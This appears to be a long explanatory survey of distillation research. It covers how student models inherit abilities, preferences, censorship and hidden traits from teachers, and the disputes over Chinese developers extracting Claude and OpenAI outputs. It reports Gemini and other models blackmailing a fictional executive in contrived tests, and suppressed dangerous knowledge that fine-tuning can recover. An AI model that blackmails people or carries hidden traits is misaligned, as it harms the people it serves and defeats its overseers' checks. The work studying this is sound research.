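A result on hidden reasoning may be the most useful one for developers who learn from closed models. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on medical answers without full reasoning traces. Supervised training lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and cut its answers from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300, because the model was learning to write short answers. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept the answers at about 4,200 tokens. The demonstrations gave the teacher examples of good answers, but the teacher still reasoned in its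 own way.

Self-distillation also works when the stronger model's probabilities are unavailable, because it needs only written demonstrations from the stronger model and takes the probabilities from the student itself. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training and four times as much time. The student can also learn odd habits, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevents this.

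### Notes from a larger teacher

Ye and colleagues developed a similar method, On-Policy Context Distillation, a month later. Their context is usually a list of general lessons, not a demonstration for each question. In one experiment, a model worked through 30 problems and, after each, wrote down anything that might help with future ones, without seeing the correct answers. One note was to look for repeating cycles in problems about remainders. The list then went into the prompt of the teacher, whose weights stayed frozen. The student answered new problems without the list, and training reduced the reverse KL between student and teacher, calculated over the 256 tokens to which the student gave the highest probability.

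The first experiments used a teacher and student of the same size. The table gives accuracy in percent when the researchers selected the most helpful list of notes in advance. In Frozen Lake, the model must cross a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban it must push a box to a target.

| Method | Maths, 8B | Frozen Lake, 1.7B | Sokoban, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 75.0 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
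| Notes in the prompt | 79.0 | 31.4 | 48.4 |
| Older context distillation | 79.5 | 35.2 | 51.6 |
| On-Policy Context Distillation | 80.9 | 38.3 | 53.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the notes, and the training method added only one to three points. Those differences are uncertain because the researchers saved the model every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy. The trained student could do better than the model with notes in its prompt because it also trained on additional problems. Neither method did much harm to the model's old abilities. On a test of following instructions, the Frozen Lake model's score fell from 67.3% to 66.7% with the new method and to 65.4% with the older one.

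The results for a larger teacher are more relevant to what a weak student can absorb. Qwen3-8B wrote notes on maths problems and then taught students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, both of which improved. When the researchers put the same notes in the small students' prompts instead, the students could be less accurate than with no notes. This matches the earlier evidence that weak models often can't apply a strong model's advice. Training avoids this problem because the teacher applies the advice and the student only has to learn from the teacher's corrections. However, the gain can't be credited to the notes alone, because an 8B teacher would probably have improved the smaller students without them, and the comparison doesn't include that case.

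A second experiment measured forgetting when the teacher was larger than the student. A 7B teacher had detailed instructions for judging whether statements violate safety standards, and a 3B student learned to make the same judgements without them. The student did better with the new method than with the older one. It also kept its original accuracy on medical questions, while the older method left it about 4 points lower.

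Ye and colleagues also let a model teach itself, with the teacher always using the student's latest weights. In Sokoban, this reached only 18.8%, compared with 53.9% for a frozen teacher, and training sometimes collapsed. Shenfeld and colleagues also found such instability, and avoided it by updating the teacher slowly.

### When a student can't teach itself

Self-distillation works only if the model behaves better with the demonstration in its prompt. If it doesn't, the teacher and student give nearly the same probabilities, and the student has nothing to learn. If the demonstration makes the model's answers worse, the student learns to give worse answers too. In the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a 3B Qwen2.5 model did worse with self-distillation than with supervised training. The 7B model did 4 points better with self-distillation, and the 14B model 7 points better.

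Even a small model can sometimes be its own teacher. In Frozen Lake, a 1.7B model learned a good deal from its own notes, because the game is simple and the notes visibly helped it. A developer can check in advance whether demonstrations help a model by comparing its accuracy with and without them in the prompt. If they don't, a larger open-weight model can be the teacher instead, as in the experiment with Qwen3-8B. If the only stronger model is closed, the remaining option is usually supervised imitation, which has a higher risk of forgetting.

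Even a capable model can't learn everything through self-distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty using it to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes long reasoning traces. Self-distillation preserves old abilities by keeping the student close to its original behaviour, and learning to reason at length requires a large change in that behaviour. Supervised imitation can make that change, as DeepSeek's students showed, but it protects the student's other abilities much less.

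## What passes to the student besides ability?

A student can also pick up its teacher's preferences, mistakes and evasions, which are often visible in the training text. The student of the overfitted chemistry specialist, for example, skipped its working because its teacher did. But imitation copies whatever affects the teacher's outputs, even if a reader wouldn't notice it, so a student can acquire a preference from text that seems unrelated to that preference. It can also fail to acquire an ability that its teacher still has but never shows, because that ability doesn't affect the outputs.

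### Preferences in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a model a preference, for instance by telling it that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining lists. The copy came to prefer owls too. The teacher in this experiment is the same model as the student with a preference added, so ability plays no part in the result.

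The main experiments used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI no longer lets customers fine-tune. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the test on models that anyone can download. Each teacher wrote 30,000 continuations, and the researchers kept 10,000 after filtering. They trained students on these with LoRA, using five random seeds, and compared these students with controls trained on lists from the same model without the preference.

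The effect varied by preference and by model. With Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared for several animals, including pandas and eagles, and was stronger for politicians. Donald Trump appeared in about 0.06% of the control student's answers and about 78% of answers from the student whose teacher favoured him. But when the teacher favoured dogs, tigers or elephants, that animal came up less often in the student's answers than in the control's. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less well than numbers.

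Nobody reading the lists would have found the preference. A simple statistical classifier separated the lists of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. As a side effect of the training, the share of usable answers Qwen gave to the question about its favourite animal fell from 99% to about 50%.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) later found the effect in other kinds of text, across eight new fine-tuning tasks, again with large differences between traits. When the teacher wrote summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to transfer together, so a student can also acquire preferences related to its teacher's.

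### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why unrelated text can carry a trait. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher then takes a small training step $\varepsilon d$ that gives it the trait. Let $J$ describe how much each output on the unrelated prompts changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on those prompts have then moved by about $\varepsilon J d$. If the student takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ to match them, using squared error, its weights change by

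$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^{\top} J d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J d \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student's step points partly in the same direction as the teacher's whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs at all, and it never points away from the teacher's. Since the teacher's step made the trait stronger, the student's step does too. The argument holds even when the prompts are unrelated to the trait.

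For example, suppose a teacher and student each have two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that start at zero. A model's preference for owls is $w_1$, and the numbers it writes depend only on $w_1 + w_2$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $w_1$, and so the sum, to 0.1. Training the student on the teacher's numbers raises both of its weights equally, to 0.05 each, because only their sum affects the numbers. The student therefore ends up with half of the teacher's preference for owls. If the student were a different model whose preference for owls was $w_1 - w_2$, the same training would leave that preference at zero.

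The theorem covers only a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the multi-step case with a small network that has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same random weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% by guessing.

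In this case, the student gained an ability through outputs unrelated to that ability. Its updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would improve digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they had a small component in that direction on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed that component from every update, the student matched the three extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

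The theorem is about changes to weights, so it gives no reason to expect the same effect from number lists placed in a prompt.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how language models transmit a preference through lists of numbers. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity in a consistent direction. When the researchers added that shift directly, without the instruction, the model's number lists still transmitted the preference. The lists transmitted almost nothing if the instruction stayed but the shift was removed. Fine-tuning a student on the lists moved its activity in nearly the same direction.

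Shifting the model in that direction makes it talk more about cats, as expected, but also slightly changes which numbers it writes, which is an accident of the particular model. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by shifting in the same direction, which also gives it the liking for cats. In another model, the direction for cats affects numbers differently. Blank and colleagues found that shifting OLMo 3 towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same trait. Their account also explains some of the failures to transfer. Preferences for four animals, including raccoons and frogs, never transferred, and the shift couldn't make Qwen name those animals at all.

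Training on random numbers can change a model's preferences even when no model generated the numbers. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, generated uniform random numbers with a program and estimated how training on each one would change a small Llama model's preference for elephants. They then left the 27% of numbers least favourable to that preference out of the loss. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. The numbers that worked best differed between models and between training runs with different seeds, as one would expect if the link between numbers and animals is accidental.

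### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer depends heavily on how the developer trains and tests the student. Qwen2.5-7B picked up a preference for cats best at a LoRA rank of 8 and a preference for eagles best at a rank of 64. The effect disappeared when training updated all the weights.

The system prompt, the general instructions before a conversation, mattered just as much. The table shows how often, in percent, students with a LoRA rank of 8 named wolves when their teacher loved wolves. The system prompt identified the student as Qwen or ChatGPT, or was empty.

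| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8 | 18.8 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.9 | 97.9 | 13.0 |
| Empty | 1.6 | 18.0 | 19.9 |

Under each test prompt, the student trained with that prompt named wolves most often. The other two students named wolves nearly equally often, so their rates are probably how often the model names wolves under that prompt when nothing has transferred.

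Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank (LoRA) updates. But calling the effect a "LoRA artifact" is too general, since Kitkana and Arora updated all the weights of a small network and it still learned to recognise digits. Outsiders also can't tell whether the original results with GPT-4.1 depended on LoRA, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

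Two other findings suggest the effect is less fragile in some conditions. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Draganov and colleagues found that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Gisler and colleagues in which hidden traits survived faithful paraphrasing of the training text, so rewording a teacher's answers may not remove them.

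### A censored teacher and a finance student

Many Chinese models refuse or soften answers about some political subjects, and American firms that want to use them as teachers worry that their own models will inherit this behavior. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla tested this in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, published by the San Francisco company CTGT in July 2026. They trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. They inserted a hint where the student's reasoning went wrong, then trained the student on the corrected continuation.

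The censorship test had 152 pairs of questions. Each pair asked about a sensitive Chinese subject and a similar one elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The pairing distinguishes a model that avoids all difficult history from one that avoids specifically China's. Four models from different American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with a set of 96 human scores. The table gives average scores for the 76 pairs on core political subjects.

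| Model | Chinese subjects | Matched subjects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek's student | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |
| Student of its own corrected text | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |

DeepSeek's student improved at financial reasoning without becoming more censored. The other 76 pairs, which covered politically significant economic events, also showed no sign of inherited censorship.

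CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. It sells distilled models to financial firms, and Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that such firms have held back from using models based on Chinese ones, partly because they fear inherited censorship. Semafor also reports that the models CTGT sells don't use Chinese models, that the test covers only one pair of models, and that it doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can check the work.

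The design made it unlikely that censorship would transfer. In the forum post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, company founder Gorlla writes that the training data contained nothing sensitive about China, and that earlier work on subliminal learning predicts no transfer between models with different starting weights. A commenter quotes the company's report as listing only 176 on-policy training examples. The student also seems to have learned little that was specific to DeepSeek, because a copy trained on its own corrected text did equally well in finance.

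### Broad training between unrelated models

Broader training data gave the opposite result. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy had Qwen3.5-9B answer 20,000 prompts from the general mixture used to fine-tune the open model Olmo 3. He then trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on the answers and tested it with questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors. Llama denied about 1% of the documented facts without this training and about 35% with it. Qwen denied about 44%.

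Direct examples can't explain this, because a classifier found only four China-sensitive answers among the 20,000, and removing them made no real difference. Ordinary subliminal learning is also an unlikely cause, since the two models come from different developers. Conmy says follow-up work points to general political content in the training data, from which the student could have learned to discuss governments deferentially.

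The narrow subject probably protected CTGT's student at least as much as the different starting model did. A hundred or so corrections to financial calculations contain almost no information about how DeepSeek handles politics, while 20,000 answers on every kind of subject contain a good deal about Qwen. The students also differed, since GPT-OSS-120B had already been trained in how to answer political questions, whereas Llama was a base model and had to learn its whole manner of answering from its teacher. Gorlla plans to test a Chinese student with a Chinese teacher next, but CTGT's test would be more informative about real risks if it also used broad prompts.

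Google DeepMind's interpretability team found similar transfer in its own models in June 2026. Gemini models sometimes doubt that the year is 2026, and in one contrived test they blackmail a fictional executive. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts. The student showed both behaviours when trained on answers from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely lost them when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from other companies' models. The researchers consider this evidence against subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models started from different weights.

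They then searched for the answers responsible. Replacing Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts that involved dates with another model's removed most of the confusion about the year, and replacing its answers to 540 role-playing prompts removed most of the blackmail. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect. Without examples of how to play a role, the student apparently relies on what the remaining answers imply about its teacher, whereas another model's answers show it a different way to behave.

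Conmy's experiments with open models gave similar results. Imitating Gemma 4 31B's answers raised the blackmail rate of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super from about 5% to 26%. Removing the role-playing prompts from the data left the rate at 26%, but having another model answer them reduced it to 9%. In the censorship case, adding 660 questions about China with honest answers reduced the Llama student's rate of denial from over 30% to about 5%. A developer who knows which trait to look for can therefore correct it with relatively few counterexamples. Filtering the data requires less knowledge of the trait but works badly.

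Not every trait transfers, even with broad data. Training a Qwen base model on Gemma's answers didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a base version of OLMo called itself Claude in 53% of its answers after training on text by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 3% after training on human-written text. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on what the student called itself.

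### Abilities the teacher hides

Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous ability from a model by "unlearning", further training that makes the model perform badly at it. This usually suppresses the ability without removing it, and a little fine-tuning on the relevant subject brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a suppressed ability passes to a student in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

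Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. They next trained a student, a new network of the same design with random starting weights, to match the suppressed model's probabilities. Then they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, as an attacker might. The suppressed model recovered its Korean quickly, while the student learned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean. Results were similar for students of a model that could add and subtract but had lost multiplication and division.

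Hinton's student could learn about 3s from its teacher's small probabilities, but one of Lee's methods removes such clues about Korean by training the teacher to assign equal probability to every possible token when it reads the language. Students relearned skills faster when the teacher's skills were less completely suppressed, as with a method that left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy in multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the best method.

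The student's starting weights also matter. Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to match a model trained only on English, until their outputs were almost identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly, while a randomly initialised student of the same teacher did not. So two models can behave alike but differ greatly in what a small amount of training can bring out. This also means that distillation can't remove an ability the student already has, and most students today have been pretrained on text about nearly everything.

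Starting from random weights is expensive, because the student has to learn everything else again. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, called UNDO, damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original is lost. A higher $\alpha$ makes the ability harder to recover but takes more training to repair. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. The developer also has to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would mean checking all of it.

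The method worked less well on a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, when Lee and colleagues used it to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. The knowledge became harder to recover, but the model's score on general knowledge (MMLU) fell by 4.9% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since the text they used amounted to only 0.015% of its original pretraining data.

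## How much of the progress of open models comes from imitation?

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of training on their models' outputs without permission. Controlled experiments show that imitation can greatly raise a student model's scores, but they don't show how much it contributed to any particular commercial model. Commercial developers also collect their own data, design their own training methods and run their own reinforcement learning, and they rarely publish all the details.

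### How far behind are open models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the strongest open-weight models had trailed the strongest closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It measures the time between the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model and the day the open model's weights became public.

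| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

These figures depend on the date of measurement. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, the model matched a 64-day-old Claude model. It was still the best open model on December 3, so by then open models were 93 days behind. This is one reason Raschka's release-day figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch's average.

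Raschka's counts also leave out models that companies use privately, so the real lag may be longer. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and develops open models at the Allen Institute for AI, says that Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

### Why a short lag doesn't measure imitation

An open developer can also catch up by getting more chips, hiring good researchers or using other companies' methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. It also describes a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months from limited public information.

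In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but Kimi K2.5 probably took much less. Some of the reduction could have come from training on a teacher's answers and some from better methods. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot claims that the architecture of a later model, Kimi K3, by itself delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of computation.

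The gap hasn't narrowed steadily, either. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, gives approximate values from Epoch's chart. The best Chinese models were about 26 points behind the best American ones in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and 9 points behind in November 2025. SCSP warns against inferring a cause from the narrowing gap, although it favours stronger measures against unauthorised distillation.

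### What the companies reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. In June, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this case the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. The table gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges and a rough estimate of their size in tokens, based on Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

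| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens (billions) | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34–85 | agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 | coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288–720 | agents, software engineering, long tasks |

On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked parts of the effort to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

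A provider can see what its own model wrote and to which accounts, but not what the recipients did with the text, so OpenAI calls the activity "consistent with" distillation. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It is also common outside China. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that NVIDIA's recent Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

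### What the volume of data can prove

Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model's later training. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, by comparison, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, overstates the comparison when it says that, even after dividing the text among the three companies, each share would be orders of magnitude larger than DeepSeek-R1's supervised dataset, which Epoch puts at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal share would be roughly 8 to 21 times larger, and the actual shares were far from equal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to less than 4 billion tokens, fewer than in R1's dataset.

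Lambert expects DeepSeek's exchanges to have had a negligible effect on its next model, but the low number of exchanges doesn't prove that. Muennighoff's team greatly improved a model with 1,000 reasoning traces, and Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. A better reason to expect little effect is that DeepSeek already had strong reasoning models of its own, so it had less to gain from a modest number of examples.

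A high count doesn't prove a large effect either, because the gain per example falls quickly. Muennighoff's team gained little by using 59,000 traces instead of 1,000. Many exchanges may also never be used for imitation, since developers can use a strong model to grade answers, clean data or write new tasks. Lambert notes that a particular teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

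The number of exchanges also doesn't match how well the companies' models perform. Anthropic attributes nearly four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot's Kimi models have led the open-weight field. This comparison is only suggestive, because the companies differ in many other ways and Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detected.

### Can text alone transfer much?

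Distillation can work well even when the student sees only the teacher's text. DeepSeek's students trained only on R1's text, yet the 32B student came close to R1 in competition maths. Epoch compares the students' scores with those of ordinary models and finds that distillation replaced several times as much pretraining computation on graduate-level science questions, and orders of magnitude more in maths. These students are the clearest counterexample to the argument that distillation through an API can't achieve much because the API hides most of the teacher's probabilities and the imitation models of 2023 mainly copied style.

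A closed teacher is less useful because it hides its probabilities, which rules out ordinary on-policy distillation. Hidden reasoning is probably a bigger obstacle. OpenAI found that students learned more from exact reasoning traces than from summaries, and Lambert thinks a closed model's answers would be very hard to train on without its reasoning.

Single benchmarks can exaggerate the benefit, so Epoch also looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 did better on several benchmarks than other open models of its size, despite training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. The small models do worse on tasks that require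 a lot of factual knowledge, as the experiments on imitation suggest they would.

From this, Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can save a developer several times the computation it spends, but probably not ten times. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. If distillation tripled the value of a developer's computation, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold, and the developer would still have to make up the rest in other ways.

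Epoch argues that the alternatives to distillation help American and Chinese companies alike. Both have excellent researchers, and each can read the other's papers just as easily. Distillation mostly helps whoever is behind, so Epoch finds it the most convincing explanation of how developers with less computation could keep up. Epoch still considers computation the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.

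### A head start or the main driver?

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert sees a teacher's answers mainly as a way to get a model started. The reinforcement learning that follows needs the model's own attempts, which a teacher's text can't replace, and generating those attempts takes most of the computation. As developers do more reinforcement learning, the share of a model's ability that comes from imitation should fall.

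A closed model could still grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way. CNAS considers such grading important because judging a long programming task requires a very capable model. Lambert replies that such grades are unreliable, that using the strongest models at this scale would cost too much, and that DeepSeek's sample was tiny.

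Lambert also doubts that access to the best model matters much. The developers of Olmo and OpenThoughts have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller one often works better. If an open-weight model can be the teacher, blocking access to Claude or GPT would slow other developers less than expected.

Kimi K3 became a test case in July 2026, when it scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation from closed American models contributed relatively little at most. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a review on the forum LessWrong, agrees that distillation doesn't come close to fully explaining the model's abilities, but thinks that Moonshot did distill Claude, probably Claude Fable in particular. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, considers Fable unlikely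 because Fable 5 came out on June 9 and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, which left about five weeks to collect answers, train on them and finish the model.

The dates support Lambert on this point, but Moonshot could still have learned from older Claude models, which it had allegedly been using since before February. The dates also don't apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in November. Lambert isn't a neutral observer, because Olmo learned from a mixture of open and closed models, and he worries that hasty rules against distillation would harm academic researchers and small companies.

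### The case for a large advantage

Anthropic claims that the three companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

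CNAS gives the most detailed version of the strategic argument. A developer that uses an American model to generate data saves its own scarce chips for other work, and a stronger starting model gains more from reinforcement learning. If the developer then releases its weights, other companies can learn from the new model without querying the American model. Counts of exchanges with the American model would miss that benefit.

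CNAS cites the effort companies put into imitation as evidence that the gains are large. For example, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But this shows only that the companies expect the benefit to exceed the cost, which may be low compared with running their own experiments. Similarly, the LessWrong review argues that Moonshot would want Claude's answers even if they helped only a little.

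CNAS also notes that China has a less developed industry for supplying expert-written data and training tasks, so its companies may depend on American models instead. That is plausible, but they could also generate data with their own models or other open ones. Anthropic's claim may well be true, but the company doesn't report how large the gain is in its post, and it uses the claim to defend chip export controls, which it supports.

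Researchers have also looked for signs of distillation in models' strengths and weaknesses. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the frontier in maths and in an independent British test of cyber skills, and suggests that these weaknesses could point to distillation. CNAS considers nearly the opposite pattern, in which Chinese models come close to the frontier in programming and technical subjects but lag on abstract puzzles. It concludes that distillation could explain this pattern, but that it could be explained equally well by companies putting their limited resources into economically useful skills. Such profiles can't show whether a model was distilled if weakness in maths and strength in technical subjects can both be read as signs of it.

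### What would settle it

To measure the gain directly, CNAS describes training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Both copies would then need the same reinforcement learning, because the dispute is largely about whether an early advantage remains after that training.

The result would depend on what replaces the missing data. Without access to Claude, a company would probably use an open-weight teacher, pay people to write examples or do more reinforcement learning. A useful experiment would therefore include copies trained with each substitute at equal cost, and would record how much computation each needed to reach the same score. If the copy trained on Claude's answers reached that score a month before the best alternative, access to Claude would have saved a month.

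No single percentage would describe how much of a model's progress came from imitation. Suppose a model scores 20 without teacher data or extensive reinforcement learning, 30 with either one, and 60 with both. Removing either one lowers the score from 60 to 30, so each appears to be responsible for 30 of the 40 points gained. People could therefore cite the same experiment as evidence that either distillation or reinforcement learning was the main reason for the progress.

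Nobody outside the companies can run the full test, because it would need a Chinese developer's base model, its private training data and the extracted answers. CNAS puts the cost of the training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B is a partial substitute. The copy trained on R1's traces beat the copy trained by reinforcement learning alone by 26 points on AIME 2024, but DeepSeek didn't give the first copy any reinforcement learning afterwards. Researchers could add that step on a smaller model with an open recipe such as Olmo's. If the difference disappeared after long training, that would support Lambert's view of distillation as a head start, while a difference that persisted would make the case for a lasting advantage much stronger.
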